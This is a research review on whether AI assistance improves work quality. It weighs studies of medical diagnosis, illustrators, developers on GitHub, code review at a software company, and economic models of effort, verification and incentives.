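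When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show two places where information went missing:

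- Users often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the relevant information. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model.
- Users then struggled to pick out the good suggestions. About 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, and so were about 39% of those in users' final answers. That is only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

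Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model prompted to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far better than real people but still 34 percentage points below the models alone. Much of the loss may therefore come from passing a case through a conversation, whether the user is a person or a model.

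The comparison with AI alone is also somewhat unfair to the participants. The models read a complete written case, which a real patient doesn't have. An answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants with AI named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer, because both groups started from the same scenarios and wrote their own lists.

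Other recent trials found large benefits from AI but are less useful for testing this view, because they mainly compared people with AI to people without it. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 76 physicians diagnosed rare diseases with internet search alone or with search and a specialised model. Accuracy was 28.0% with search alone and 49.4% with both, and the time per case hardly changed. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with AI and 32.4% without it.

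Gains that large show that users can benefit greatly from a good model, but not whether they got all the benefit it could provide. Chen and colleagues found a sign that physicians had trouble spotting the model's mistakes. When physicians with the model gave a wrong diagnosis, they reported high confidence 65.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% for those who had only search.

### When people add to a model's work

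The broadest evidence outside medicine comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the analysis pooled the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older AI systems that classified things rather than writing text. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from a decision task in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%.

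Adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better than the person, but the two together outperformed either alone when the person was better. This difference, which the average hid, closely matches Merali's finding that people improved the answers of weaker models and fell short of the stronger ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the same meta-analysis, the losses were in decision tasks, while creating content brought gains, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect.

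The gains in content creation do not necessarily conflict with Merali's results, even though memos and strategy plans are content, because most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used AI much weaker than GPT-5. A person may well improve a weak model's text without making it as good as a strong model's.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. The results were similar: people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The researchers checked small samples of the agents' work by hand.

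That shortfall of 0.35 calls for caution for two reasons. First, Vaccaro and colleagues count completion time as a kind of performance, alongside measures such as accuracy. A person working with a model will rarely be faster than the model alone, so any results for time would make the combination look worse even if the work was equally good. Second, the comparison is demanding because it sets the combination against whichever did better in the experiment, the person or the model, and a manager assigning the work may not know in advance which that will be.

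The pattern also appears with newer models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to several frontier models did far better on computer-based biology tasks than novices without them, but that the models working alone often outscored the assisted novices.

People can improve on a model that is better than they are, though. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone and others while chatting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%.

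People with GPT-4o did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. People with Llama also did better than people alone, even though Llama was the weaker partner. Participants improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't simply copying. With GPT-4o, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one on an estimated 8.6% of questions, but from wrong to right on 29%.

The choice of model also mattered much less once people were involved. GPT-4o scored 32 percentage points higher than Llama when the models worked alone, but working with GPT-4o improved people's scores by only about 8 points more than working with Llama did, and even that difference was uncertain. Results only for people working with AI might have suggested that the better model hardly helped, as in Merali's experiment. Here, though, the gap shrank largely because people made up for the weaker model's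 mistakes, and they still added something to the stronger one. A flat trend in assisted grades is therefore not enough to show that people are spoiling good answers, so Merali's case for that depends on the AI-only grades.

Multiple-choice questions may make it easier to combine what a person and a model know, since the user only has to choose from a few answers. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites another success on structured work, a 2024 study in which people and AI assessed the quality of systematic reviews. Together they were 89% to 96% accurate, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

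Being able to question the model may matter too. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older dataset of 1,621 people who received an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't reply. Those people gained when the advice was right, but they did worse than people who had no AI on every question where it was wrong.

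## The view that workers choose to take the gain as saved time

Workers may be able to turn better drafts into better final work but decide that the improvement isn't worth their time. Grades would then stay flat even though AI makes workers more productive, because they take the gain as saved time, much as someone with a faster train may leave home later and arrive at the usual time.

Economists describe this decision in terms of the marginal return, which is the extra reward from a little more work. A worker stops when the reward from another ten minutes is no longer worth the time and effort. That depends on how much those ten minutes would improve the piece, which may have little to do with how good it already is.

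### When another ten minutes stops paying

Suppose each grade point is worth $3 to a worker, through pay, reputation or pride, and every ten minutes of work costs the worker $1.50. Without AI, the piece starts at grade 1 and gains a point every ten minutes, up to grade 4 after half an hour. Each ten minutes adds $3 of value and costs $1.50, so the worker continues to grade 4.

With AI, the draft starts at a grade of 4, and each further ten minutes of work adds only 0.2 points, worth 60 cents. The worker therefore stops at once, with the same grade as before and half an hour saved. Spending that half hour on the draft would have raised the grade to 4.6, but it would have cost $4.50 and brought in $1.80.

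The grade stays flat here only because the draft happens to match the grade at which the unaided worker stops. If a better model's draft earns a 5, the worker still stops at once but now hands in a 5.

A weaker draft can lower quality. If the draft starts at 3 and is just as hard to improve, handing it in unchanged gives the worker two points above the starting grade, worth $6, and takes no time. Writing the piece by hand gives three points, worth $9, but takes $4.50 worth of time, leaving $4.50. With these numbers, the worker would rather hand in any draft graded above 2.5 than start from scratch.

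The client may want the worker to continue. If each point is worth $10 to the client, another ten minutes on the draft that starts at 4 would add $2 of value for $1.50 of time. The worker still stops, because they receive only $3 a point and would need at least $7.50 to justify the extra work.

### Illustrators who stopped early

*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test, because it tracked how the quality of artists' work changed while they were still drawing. In August and September 2024, 219 artists each illustrated two passages from well-known novels, with a limit of 150 minutes per picture. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 randomly chosen artists got access to Tiamat, a text-to-image model, and half an hour to practise with it. The other 51 worked without AI again, which shows how much people speed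 up or tire on a second picture even without AI.

The paper calls the participants professional illustrators, but many were students. The participants' average age was about 23, and only around a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design. Each received 100 yuan, and the eight best pictures in each round won prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan.

The artists recorded themselves working, and the researchers took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. Twelve experts scored the snapshots and the finished pictures from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. At least five experts scored each image, and no expert saw two stages of the same picture, so they couldn't reward visible progress. Because of technical problems, only 146 artists had usable recordings.

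Artists who used AI averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a level that had taken them an hour without it. Their progress then slowed sharply, and by the one-hour mark the gain in each 15 minutes was indistinguishable from zero. Without AI, the pictures kept improving until about two hours. Among artists who worked for the full 150 minutes, pictures made with and without AI no longer clearly differed in quality.

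Many artists stopped working when their work stopped improving. Access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes, or 0.63 standard deviations. Without AI, most artists worked close to the time limit, but with AI a second large group finished at around 60 minutes. Average final quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.25).

That average combines quite different outcomes. The table compares the picture each artist made when AI was available with the same artist's earlier picture. Chen and colleagues report the 30% directly, and the other shares follow from their totals.

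| | Better final picture | Worse final picture |
|---|---|---|
| Spent less time | About 47% | 30% |
| Spent more time | About 17% | About 6% |

So 77% of artists saved time, and 30% saved time but made a worse picture. Chen and colleagues assume these 30% deliberately gave up quality to finish sooner, which probably overstates how many did. Two pictures by the same artist can score differently for other reasons, such as the passage and the judges. Among the artists who never had AI, the correlation between first and second scores was only 0.43 (1 would be a perfect match), so many of them must also have scored lower the second time. The artists with AI did show a different overall pattern of time and quality from those without it (p = 0.005), but nobody can tell from these data which individuals made the trade on purpose.

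There is better evidence that slower progress led the artists to stop. When the gain over the previous 15 minutes was 10 points smaller, the chance of stopping was about 3 percentage points higher. This relationship was the same with and without AI. The "worse motivation" in the paper's title therefore refers to a lower return on effort, and the artists seem to have cared about quality as much as before.

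Slower progress may not fully explain why artists stopped. In the same regressions, an artist whose picture had not improved in the last 15 minutes had about a 17% chance of stopping when AI was available and a 10% chance without it. That gap could be due to chance, but if it's real, some artists also stopped for another reason, perhaps because the picture already looked finished.

The prizes may have encouraged early stopping too. An artist with little hope of reaching the top eight had no financial reason to turn a decent picture into a good one. More people might work to the end for a client who paid for each improvement.

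In HKU Bulletin's *Artists’ Dilemma* (2026), Jie Gong, one of the researchers, says that AI won't help people get the best output and that it encourages them to settle for "good enough". But in the experiment, the share of poor pictures fell and the share of high-quality ones rose when people used AI. Final quality also no longer depended on how long people worked, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the original idea now mattered more than the drawing.

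They argue that a quick start followed by slow progress is unavoidable if excellent work still takes as long as it did before. If most of the improvement comes in the first 15 minutes, each remaining minute adds less. But this holds only for tools that speed up the beginning of a job and not the end. A model that also made fine corrections quickly would shorten the whole job, and people who stopped early might then lose very little.

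### What employees do with the time

Outside experiments, a survey suggests that many employees keep some of the time AI saves for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. People who had used AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average. They also estimated their current volume of output on a scale where their output before AI was 100.

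The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved more time did not report larger increases in output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure at work, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of working hours. They point out that many jobs have a fixed quota, so an employee who finishes early earns nothing extra by doing more. Workers who saved more time also reported a bigger rise in job satisfaction, even compared with workers whose output changed by the same amount.

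Leisure probably accounts for only part of the saving. For someone who is busy most of the day, working 3.8% less frees roughly 3% of the day, more than twice the reported rise in leisure. The survey also asked about the volume of output, not its quality. An employee who used the saved time to write better reports, but no more of them, would be recorded as having unchanged output. All the figures are workers' own estimates, and errors in them would tend to hide any real link between time and output.

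### Effort, skill and a better tool

Two formal models from 2026 explore when it makes sense for a worker to do less, and whether a better tool can then make the work worse. In the model of Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, the total input to a task is

x = e + h(s, a)

where e is the worker's effort, s is skill, a is the help that AI provides, and h is what skill and AI contribute together. The value of the result, p(x), goes up with the input, but by less and less. Each unit of effort costs the worker γ, so the worker chooses e to make p(x) − γe as large as possible.

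At some level of input, x*, one more unit is worth just what it costs. The worker tops up whatever skill and AI provide until the total reaches that level:

e* = max(x* − h(s, a), 0)

While skill and AI together fall short of x*, any increase in their contribution reduces effort by the same amount, and the result doesn't change. Once they exceed x* on their own, the worker makes no effort, and every further improvement in the AI improves the result. Quality therefore stays flat only until skill and AI reach x* without effort, so effort alone does not easily explain Merali's flat grades.

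In this basic version a better tool never lowers quality. Aouad and colleagues then show two ways in which it can.

The tool sometimes fails, and the worker must decide how much to do by hand before finding out whether it will. Suppose a job is worth $10 and costs $2 of effort to do fully by hand, and the tool does either the whole job or none of it. If the tool works 70% of the time, relying on it brings $7 on average, while doing the job by hand brings $8 after the cost of effort, so the worker does it by hand and the job is always done well. If the tool works 90% of the time, relying on it brings $9 on average, so the worker relies on it. The increase in reliability therefore lowers the average value of the finished job from $10 to $9.

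A more capable tool with the same failure rate can also lower the average value of the work. Suppose a tool works 90% of the time but can do only half the job, and the worker does the other half. The job is worth $10 when the tool works and $5 when it doesn't, or $9.50 on average. If a new version does the whole job and still works 90% of the time, the average falls to $9, because the worker no longer does half and the job is worth nothing when the tool fails.

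The general condition depends on how fast returns diminish. Aouad and colleagues measure this with

A(x) = −p″(x) / p′(x)

where p′ is the gain from slightly more input and p″ is the rate at which that gain changes. If A gets larger as input increases, a more capable but unreliable tool at first lowers the average result, and may raise it again once the worker has stopped contributing. If A gets smaller, a more capable tool always helps. The loss also disappears if workers can see that the tool has failed and respond in time. Workers in these examples receive the full value of the job, so the one who relies on the 90% tool is $1 better off than by hand, even though the job is worse on average.

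Average quality can also fall because workers gradually lose skill. In this version of the model, people gain skill through effort and lose it over time. AI helps or does no harm at every level of skill, but people who make less effort slip to lower levels. Suppose skilled workers produce work graded 5 and novices produce work graded 4, and 60% of workers are skilled, for an average of 4.6. A better tool raises the skilled workers' grade to 5.2, but after some years only 40% of workers are skilled, so the average falls to 4.48.

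For this to happen, skill must fade quickly, and the AI must slow learning by more than it raises the value of the work. Aouad and colleagues cite a randomised trial of developers learning a new Python library. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding. Participants who asked conceptual questions or adapted the AI's suggestions themselves still learned, so having AI did not force them to learn less.

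### Whether to check the model's work

Effort can also mean checking what a model has produced, and that is the choice at the centre of Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker decides how likely they are to delegate a task to AI, d, and how much effort to put into checking the answer, s. The chance of success is

p(d, s) = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

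where p_w and p_a are the worker's and the AI's own success rates, and φ(s) is the chance that the worker spots an error. The three parts cover work done by hand, AI answers that are right, and AI errors that the worker catches and then fixes by redoing the task. Checking takes time, and so does redoing the task.

Huang and colleagues find that the worker's best choice is always one of three options, which are doing the task by hand, delegating without checking, and delegating and checking. In the basic model, mixing manual work and delegation is never best, so a small change in the AI or the worker can make the worker switch abruptly from one option to another. Because the employer usually loses more from a failure than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort, a switch that benefits the worker can leave the employer worse off.

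With the paper's default numbers, better AI can lower quality. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Suppose the worker can't spot AI errors at all and would save 1.2 units by delegating the task to the AI. Delegating lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, a loss of 1.4 units, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 67%, the loss falls to 1.12 units, so the worker delegates and the success rate drops from 75% to 67%.

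Quality would then rise as the AI improved further, and would return to its old level once the AI succeeded 75% of the time. Workers who are good at checking can avoid the drop altogether. In this model, they gain the most from AI, even if they are slow at doing the task themselves.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician from an existing set of chest X-ray diagnoses. With AI, the clinician took 32% less time per case, but the share of cases with all 14 labels correct fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. Correct cases per minute still rose by about 30%. The example deserves little weight because, with only 38 cases, the fall amounts to two cases. The researchers also present it as a way to supply numbers for the model, not to test it.

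Interviews suggest that people weigh up whether checking is worth the effort. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked AI work less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the task bored them. One had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Workers may therefore correct some of their over-reliance after a failure, but only if they notice it.

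*Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) analyses a model of group work and finds that access to AI can lead members to make no effort, even when the AI contributes almost nothing.

### Paying for what is easy to count

How much a worker gains from extra quality depends on how the worker is paid. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure one result much better than another. In its model, a worker has limited attention, so effort on one part of a job makes effort on the other parts harder. If the employer can count finished pieces but can't judge their quality, paying by the piece rewards speed and draws attention away from quality.

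They concluded that the harder one part of a job is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for the other parts. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer could count output perfectly. They suggested this may be why a newspaper pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary.

AI can strengthen the incentive to work fast. Suppose someone earns $15 for each accepted report and can always start another. If a report takes half an hour, ten minutes of polishing costs $5 in lost pay. If AI cuts that half hour to ten minutes, the same polishing costs $15, so it has to be worth three times as much to the worker. A bonus for high grades, like Merali's, offsets this only for people who think they can reach the threshold.

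The older evidence on piece-rate pay mostly supports the theory. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* reports that when Safelite, an American car-glass company, began paying its fitters for each windshield, productivity rose by over 40% within a year but installation quality fell. Safelite then made fitters repair any faulty installation before they could take a new job, so that they lost time if they worked carelessly.

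In an experiment at five Chinese electronics manufacturers, bonuses for output raised both production and the rate of defects, but this trade-off appeared only among workers whose basic pay was a flat rate. The researchers speculated that workers already on piece rates had little room left to speed up. The effect on quality may therefore depend on how much room workers have to speed up, which a new AI tool increases.

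Quebec changed doctors' pay from a fee for each service to a daily rate plus smaller fees. The doctors provided fewer services and spent longer on each one. IZA World of Labor counts the longer visits as better care, but time spent doesn't measure quality.

### Putting the saved time into other steps

The main argument against expecting quality to stay flat is that a worker who saves time on one part of a job can spend it on another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) formalizes this argument. The name comes from an older economic theory about jobs in which one weak part can ruin the whole, as a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring did on the space shuttle Challenger. In the paper's model, the quality of the finished work is the quality of all its steps multiplied together, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among the steps that machines don't do.

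Suppose a report has three steps and the worker has an hour. Twenty minutes on a step gives 80% quality and thirty minutes gives 90%. Without AI, the report scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. AI then does one step, also at 80%. If the worker stops after forty minutes, the score is unchanged. If the worker spends the full hour on the other two steps, it rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. Using the full hour would produce a better report than before even if the AI did its step at only 64%.

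In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a "focus mechanism" in which workers can give more attention to their remaining tasks when AI takes over others. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can think harder about strategy, and a radiologist who no longer sorts simple cases can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. Gans adds that the mechanism works only if the extra attention improves the remaining work.

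In the model of Aouad and colleagues, human effort and AI add up, so a better tool leaves less for the worker to contribute. The O-ring model multiplies them, which makes the worker's effort more valuable as the tool improves. In the example, the worker's extra twenty minutes add 0.136 to the score if the AI does its step at 80%, and 0.162 if it does it at 95%.

Which of these applies probably depends on whether the AI does one step of the work or drafts all of it. Tiamat gave the illustrators a nearly complete picture, which left them little to spend time on. A lawyer using an AI document reviewer still has to work out the whole strategy.

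The O-ring result also depends on Gans and Goldfarb's assumption that working time is fixed, so workers in their model can't go home early. This assumption fits salaried employees better than freelancers paid by the task, although the Korean survey suggests that employees also keep some of the time they save.

Some workers take longer on a task when they use AI. In the trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 worked more slowly and scored higher than those without it. The trial doesn't show that the extra time caused the higher scores, but those physicians didn't take the benefit as saved time.

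## The view that faster production leaves costs for reviewers and users

On this view, studies of AI assistance measure throughput too early. After a writer hands over a report, other people still have to check it and may have to repair it later, and it creates value only if people use it. Extra work for these reviewers and users may offset some of the time that AI saves the writer.

Suppose a report takes an hour to write and a colleague needs 20 minutes to check it. AI cuts the writing to 30 minutes, but checking now takes 35 because the writer no longer knows where the weak points are. The writer finishes twice as many reports per hour and, if every accepted report pays the same, earns twice as much per minute. But the two people's combined time per report falls only from 80 minutes to 65, so the same total working hours produce only 23% more reports.

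The problem is worse if the colleague was already checking reports all day. They used to check 24 in eight hours and now check about 14, so the team finishes fewer reports than it did before AI. Even if checking each report still took 20 minutes, the team couldn't finish more than 24 a day, however fast the writers became.

Merali's graded office tasks each ended with the grade, so they couldn't show any problems that faster production might cause later for reviewers and users. Software offers better evidence because the websites where developers store their code keep a dated record of most stages between the first draft and the published program.

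### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used such records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant website of this kind. They compared three generations of coding tools:

- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. GitHub Copilot worked this way when it launched in June 2022.
- Interactive agents, which spread in early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. Claude Code is one example.
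- Autonomous agents take on a whole task, work alone and hand back the result for review, as OpenAI's Codex can.

Code passes through several stages before it reaches a user. Developers save a set of related changes as a commit. They then propose one or more commits as a pull request, which other developers review before adding it to the project. Now and then they package the project as a release, a numbered version that people can install.

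The researchers ran a matched event study, which tracked developers before and after they first used a tool and compared them with similar developers who had not used it. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year may have been using AI privately. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, since output jumps briefly when people try something new.

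| Increase in weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | About 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | About 30% |

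Adding the columns from left to right gives the cumulative effects on commits that Demirer and colleagues report, roughly 40%, 140% and 180%. The total is only about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Nobody observed one group of developers going through all three steps, so the totals assume that effects from different groups add up.

Developers may take up a new tool just as a busy period begins, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this bias, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits were 14% higher among people who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and 23% higher among people who started using Docker, a packaging tool. Bias of that size can't explain a 109% rise.

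The averages also overstate the rise in total output, because they give each developer's percentage change the same weight. The least active quarter of developers gained 217% in commits from interactive agents, compared with 62% for the most active quarter.

Better models seemed to raise throughput further. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the tool's effect on commits rose sharply after the Opus 4.5 model came out in November 2025.

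The release figures are the least reliable in the table because they cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and they vary a lot by product. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimated changes for GitHub's interactive agent and Codex were close to zero.

A count of releases also doesn't measure what is in each release. If commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, the average release contains about twice as many commits, so users may get more new features or fixes from each version. Agents tend to write wordier code, so the 1,630% rise in lines overstates how much useful work they added. The drop from 1,630% for lines to 30% for releases is real, but it doesn't measure how much value was lost.

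### Why unlimited code would add so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a production model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as reviewing or coordinating. The output of a stage is

y = [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here x is what arrives from the previous stage, e is the effort put in at this one, and α sets how much weight x gets. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is close to zero, a stage needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, much as a car factory needs one engine per body. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ were 0.25 and code became 10% cheaper relative to review, a team minimizing its costs would use only about 2.5% more code per unit of review.

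Now suppose AI multiplies the incoming code by A and nobody puts in any more effort at the next stage. The output of that stage is then multiplied by

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when incoming code rises by 1%, measured at the starting point.

With an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3. If we assume equal weights for illustration, θ is 0.5. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Unlimited code also gives about 26%, because A^−3 approaches zero and leaves 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, and after that the lack of effort limits the stage's output.

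The researchers estimated the elasticity and θ from the autocomplete results, since autocomplete speeds up only the writing of code. The best fit was an elasticity of about 0.25 and a θ of about 0.75. With that higher weight, unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by 59%. But code must pass through five further stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one.

| Increase with autocomplete | Measured | From the formula |
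|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The right-hand column starts from the measured 228% rise in lines and applies the formula five times. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. If the model is right, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the increase in releases that faster code writing alone could bring. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they presumably also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers.

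The model explains the drop neatly, but its fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because two adjustable numbers can match five results fairly easily. Demirer and colleagues themselves call the model "highly stylized". The model also attributes the whole drop to a shortage of effort. If wordier code or fuller releases cause part of the drop, the true elasticity is higher than 0.25, and so is the ceiling.

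The ceiling also depends on human effort staying the same. Developers who write less code by hand can spend longer reviewing, as in the O-ring model, where workers put saved time into the remaining steps. The GitHub records don't show how much developers do this in practice.

### Who checks the extra code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized business-software company to examine what happened to code review as its developers sped up. The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

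The company got there in the tenth month.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (before = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them (before = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

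Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The total number of pull requests grew so much that people reviewed more than twice as many as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Reviewing AI-written changes also took longer. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision.

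The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this encourages it. They were also active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase.

Surprisingly, the company's measures of quality barely changed. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project. If quality did hold up, most of the checks the company removed were unnecessary.

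It's too early to conclude that, though. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests in general, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. A revert also requires someone to notice a problem and trace it to a particular change, which is less likely when fewer people have read the code. He and colleagues see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out other problems, such as code that is harder to maintain.

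AI's share of the doubling is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. In the researchers' main comparison, a developer's own use of AI accounted for a rise of about 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. However, these methods probably miss some of a benefit that builds up over time.

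Some of the cost was financial. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company set no limit on AI budgets, so a firm that limited its spending might have seen a smaller gain.

### What later developers inherit

Code that passes review can still slow down whoever needs to change it months later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, looked for such delays in open-source projects. It compared 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that didn't.

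Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but after two months they were no faster than the comparison group. There were lasting increases of 30% in warnings from static analysis, which is software that scans code for likely faults without running it, and 42% in a standard measure of code complexity.

The researchers think the speed gain from Cursor faded because many developers stopped using it once the excitement wore off. Projects where people were still updating their Cursor settings kept some of the extra speed, which fits this explanation. The researchers also found that projects slow down after their code becomes more complex, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by only 42%.

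Much of the rise in warnings and complexity also came from the projects getting bigger. A program with twice as much code will usually have more warnings, even if the new code is as good as the old. Once the researchers accounted for size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. That is still a drawback, but a much smaller one than the headline figures suggest. More code is also a burden if the project didn't need it.

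The best evidence against this view comes from an experiment in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). Developers first added a feature to a recipe website, with or without AI. Other developers were then randomly assigned one of these versions and extended it without AI. In all, 151 people completed a task, 95% of them professionals.

Developers who used AI in the first round finished in about 31% less time. In the second round, new developers took about as long to extend AI-assisted code as code written without AI, and the quality of their own code did not differ. So the time the first group saved doesn't seem to have made the second group's work slower or worse.

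Only 75 people took part in the second round, so the experiment could have missed a small penalty. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2. The first round wasn't randomised in the same way, because developers who liked working with AI went into the AI group. The whole experiment took place in late 2024, before autonomous agents were common, so people had probably read most of the code they submitted.

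The two studies can be reconciled. Borg and colleagues tested whether a single AI-assisted feature is harder to work with than one written by hand, and found no sign that it is. In the Cursor projects, the problems came largely from the amount of code that had accumulated. AI assistance can therefore leave a team with more code to maintain even if each line is as easy to maintain as handwritten code.

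### Poor work passed to colleagues

Evidence from offices is much weaker. People have started using the word "workslop" for AI-written work that looks finished but leaves problems for a colleague to resolve. In a September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US employees by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each case took them almost two hours to deal with.

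Those employees had to guess whether AI had written the work, and they estimated the lost time from memory. The survey also has no matching figure for poor work written without AI. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has an interest in the problem. The survey is good evidence that many employees are annoyed, but it can't show whether recipients lose more time than senders save.

### More apps and books than people use

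Even work that needs no repair has little value if nobody wants it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores to see whether the extra code reached people.

- On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026.
- On Google Play, a long decline ended at about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and the number then recovered to about 60,000.
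- In the Chrome Web Store, new browser extensions went from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026.
- SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, saw no such change.

For the first three stores, the researchers also added up how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months. They measured use by downloads for Google and Chrome and by the number of user ratings for Apple. Total use stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept declining for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

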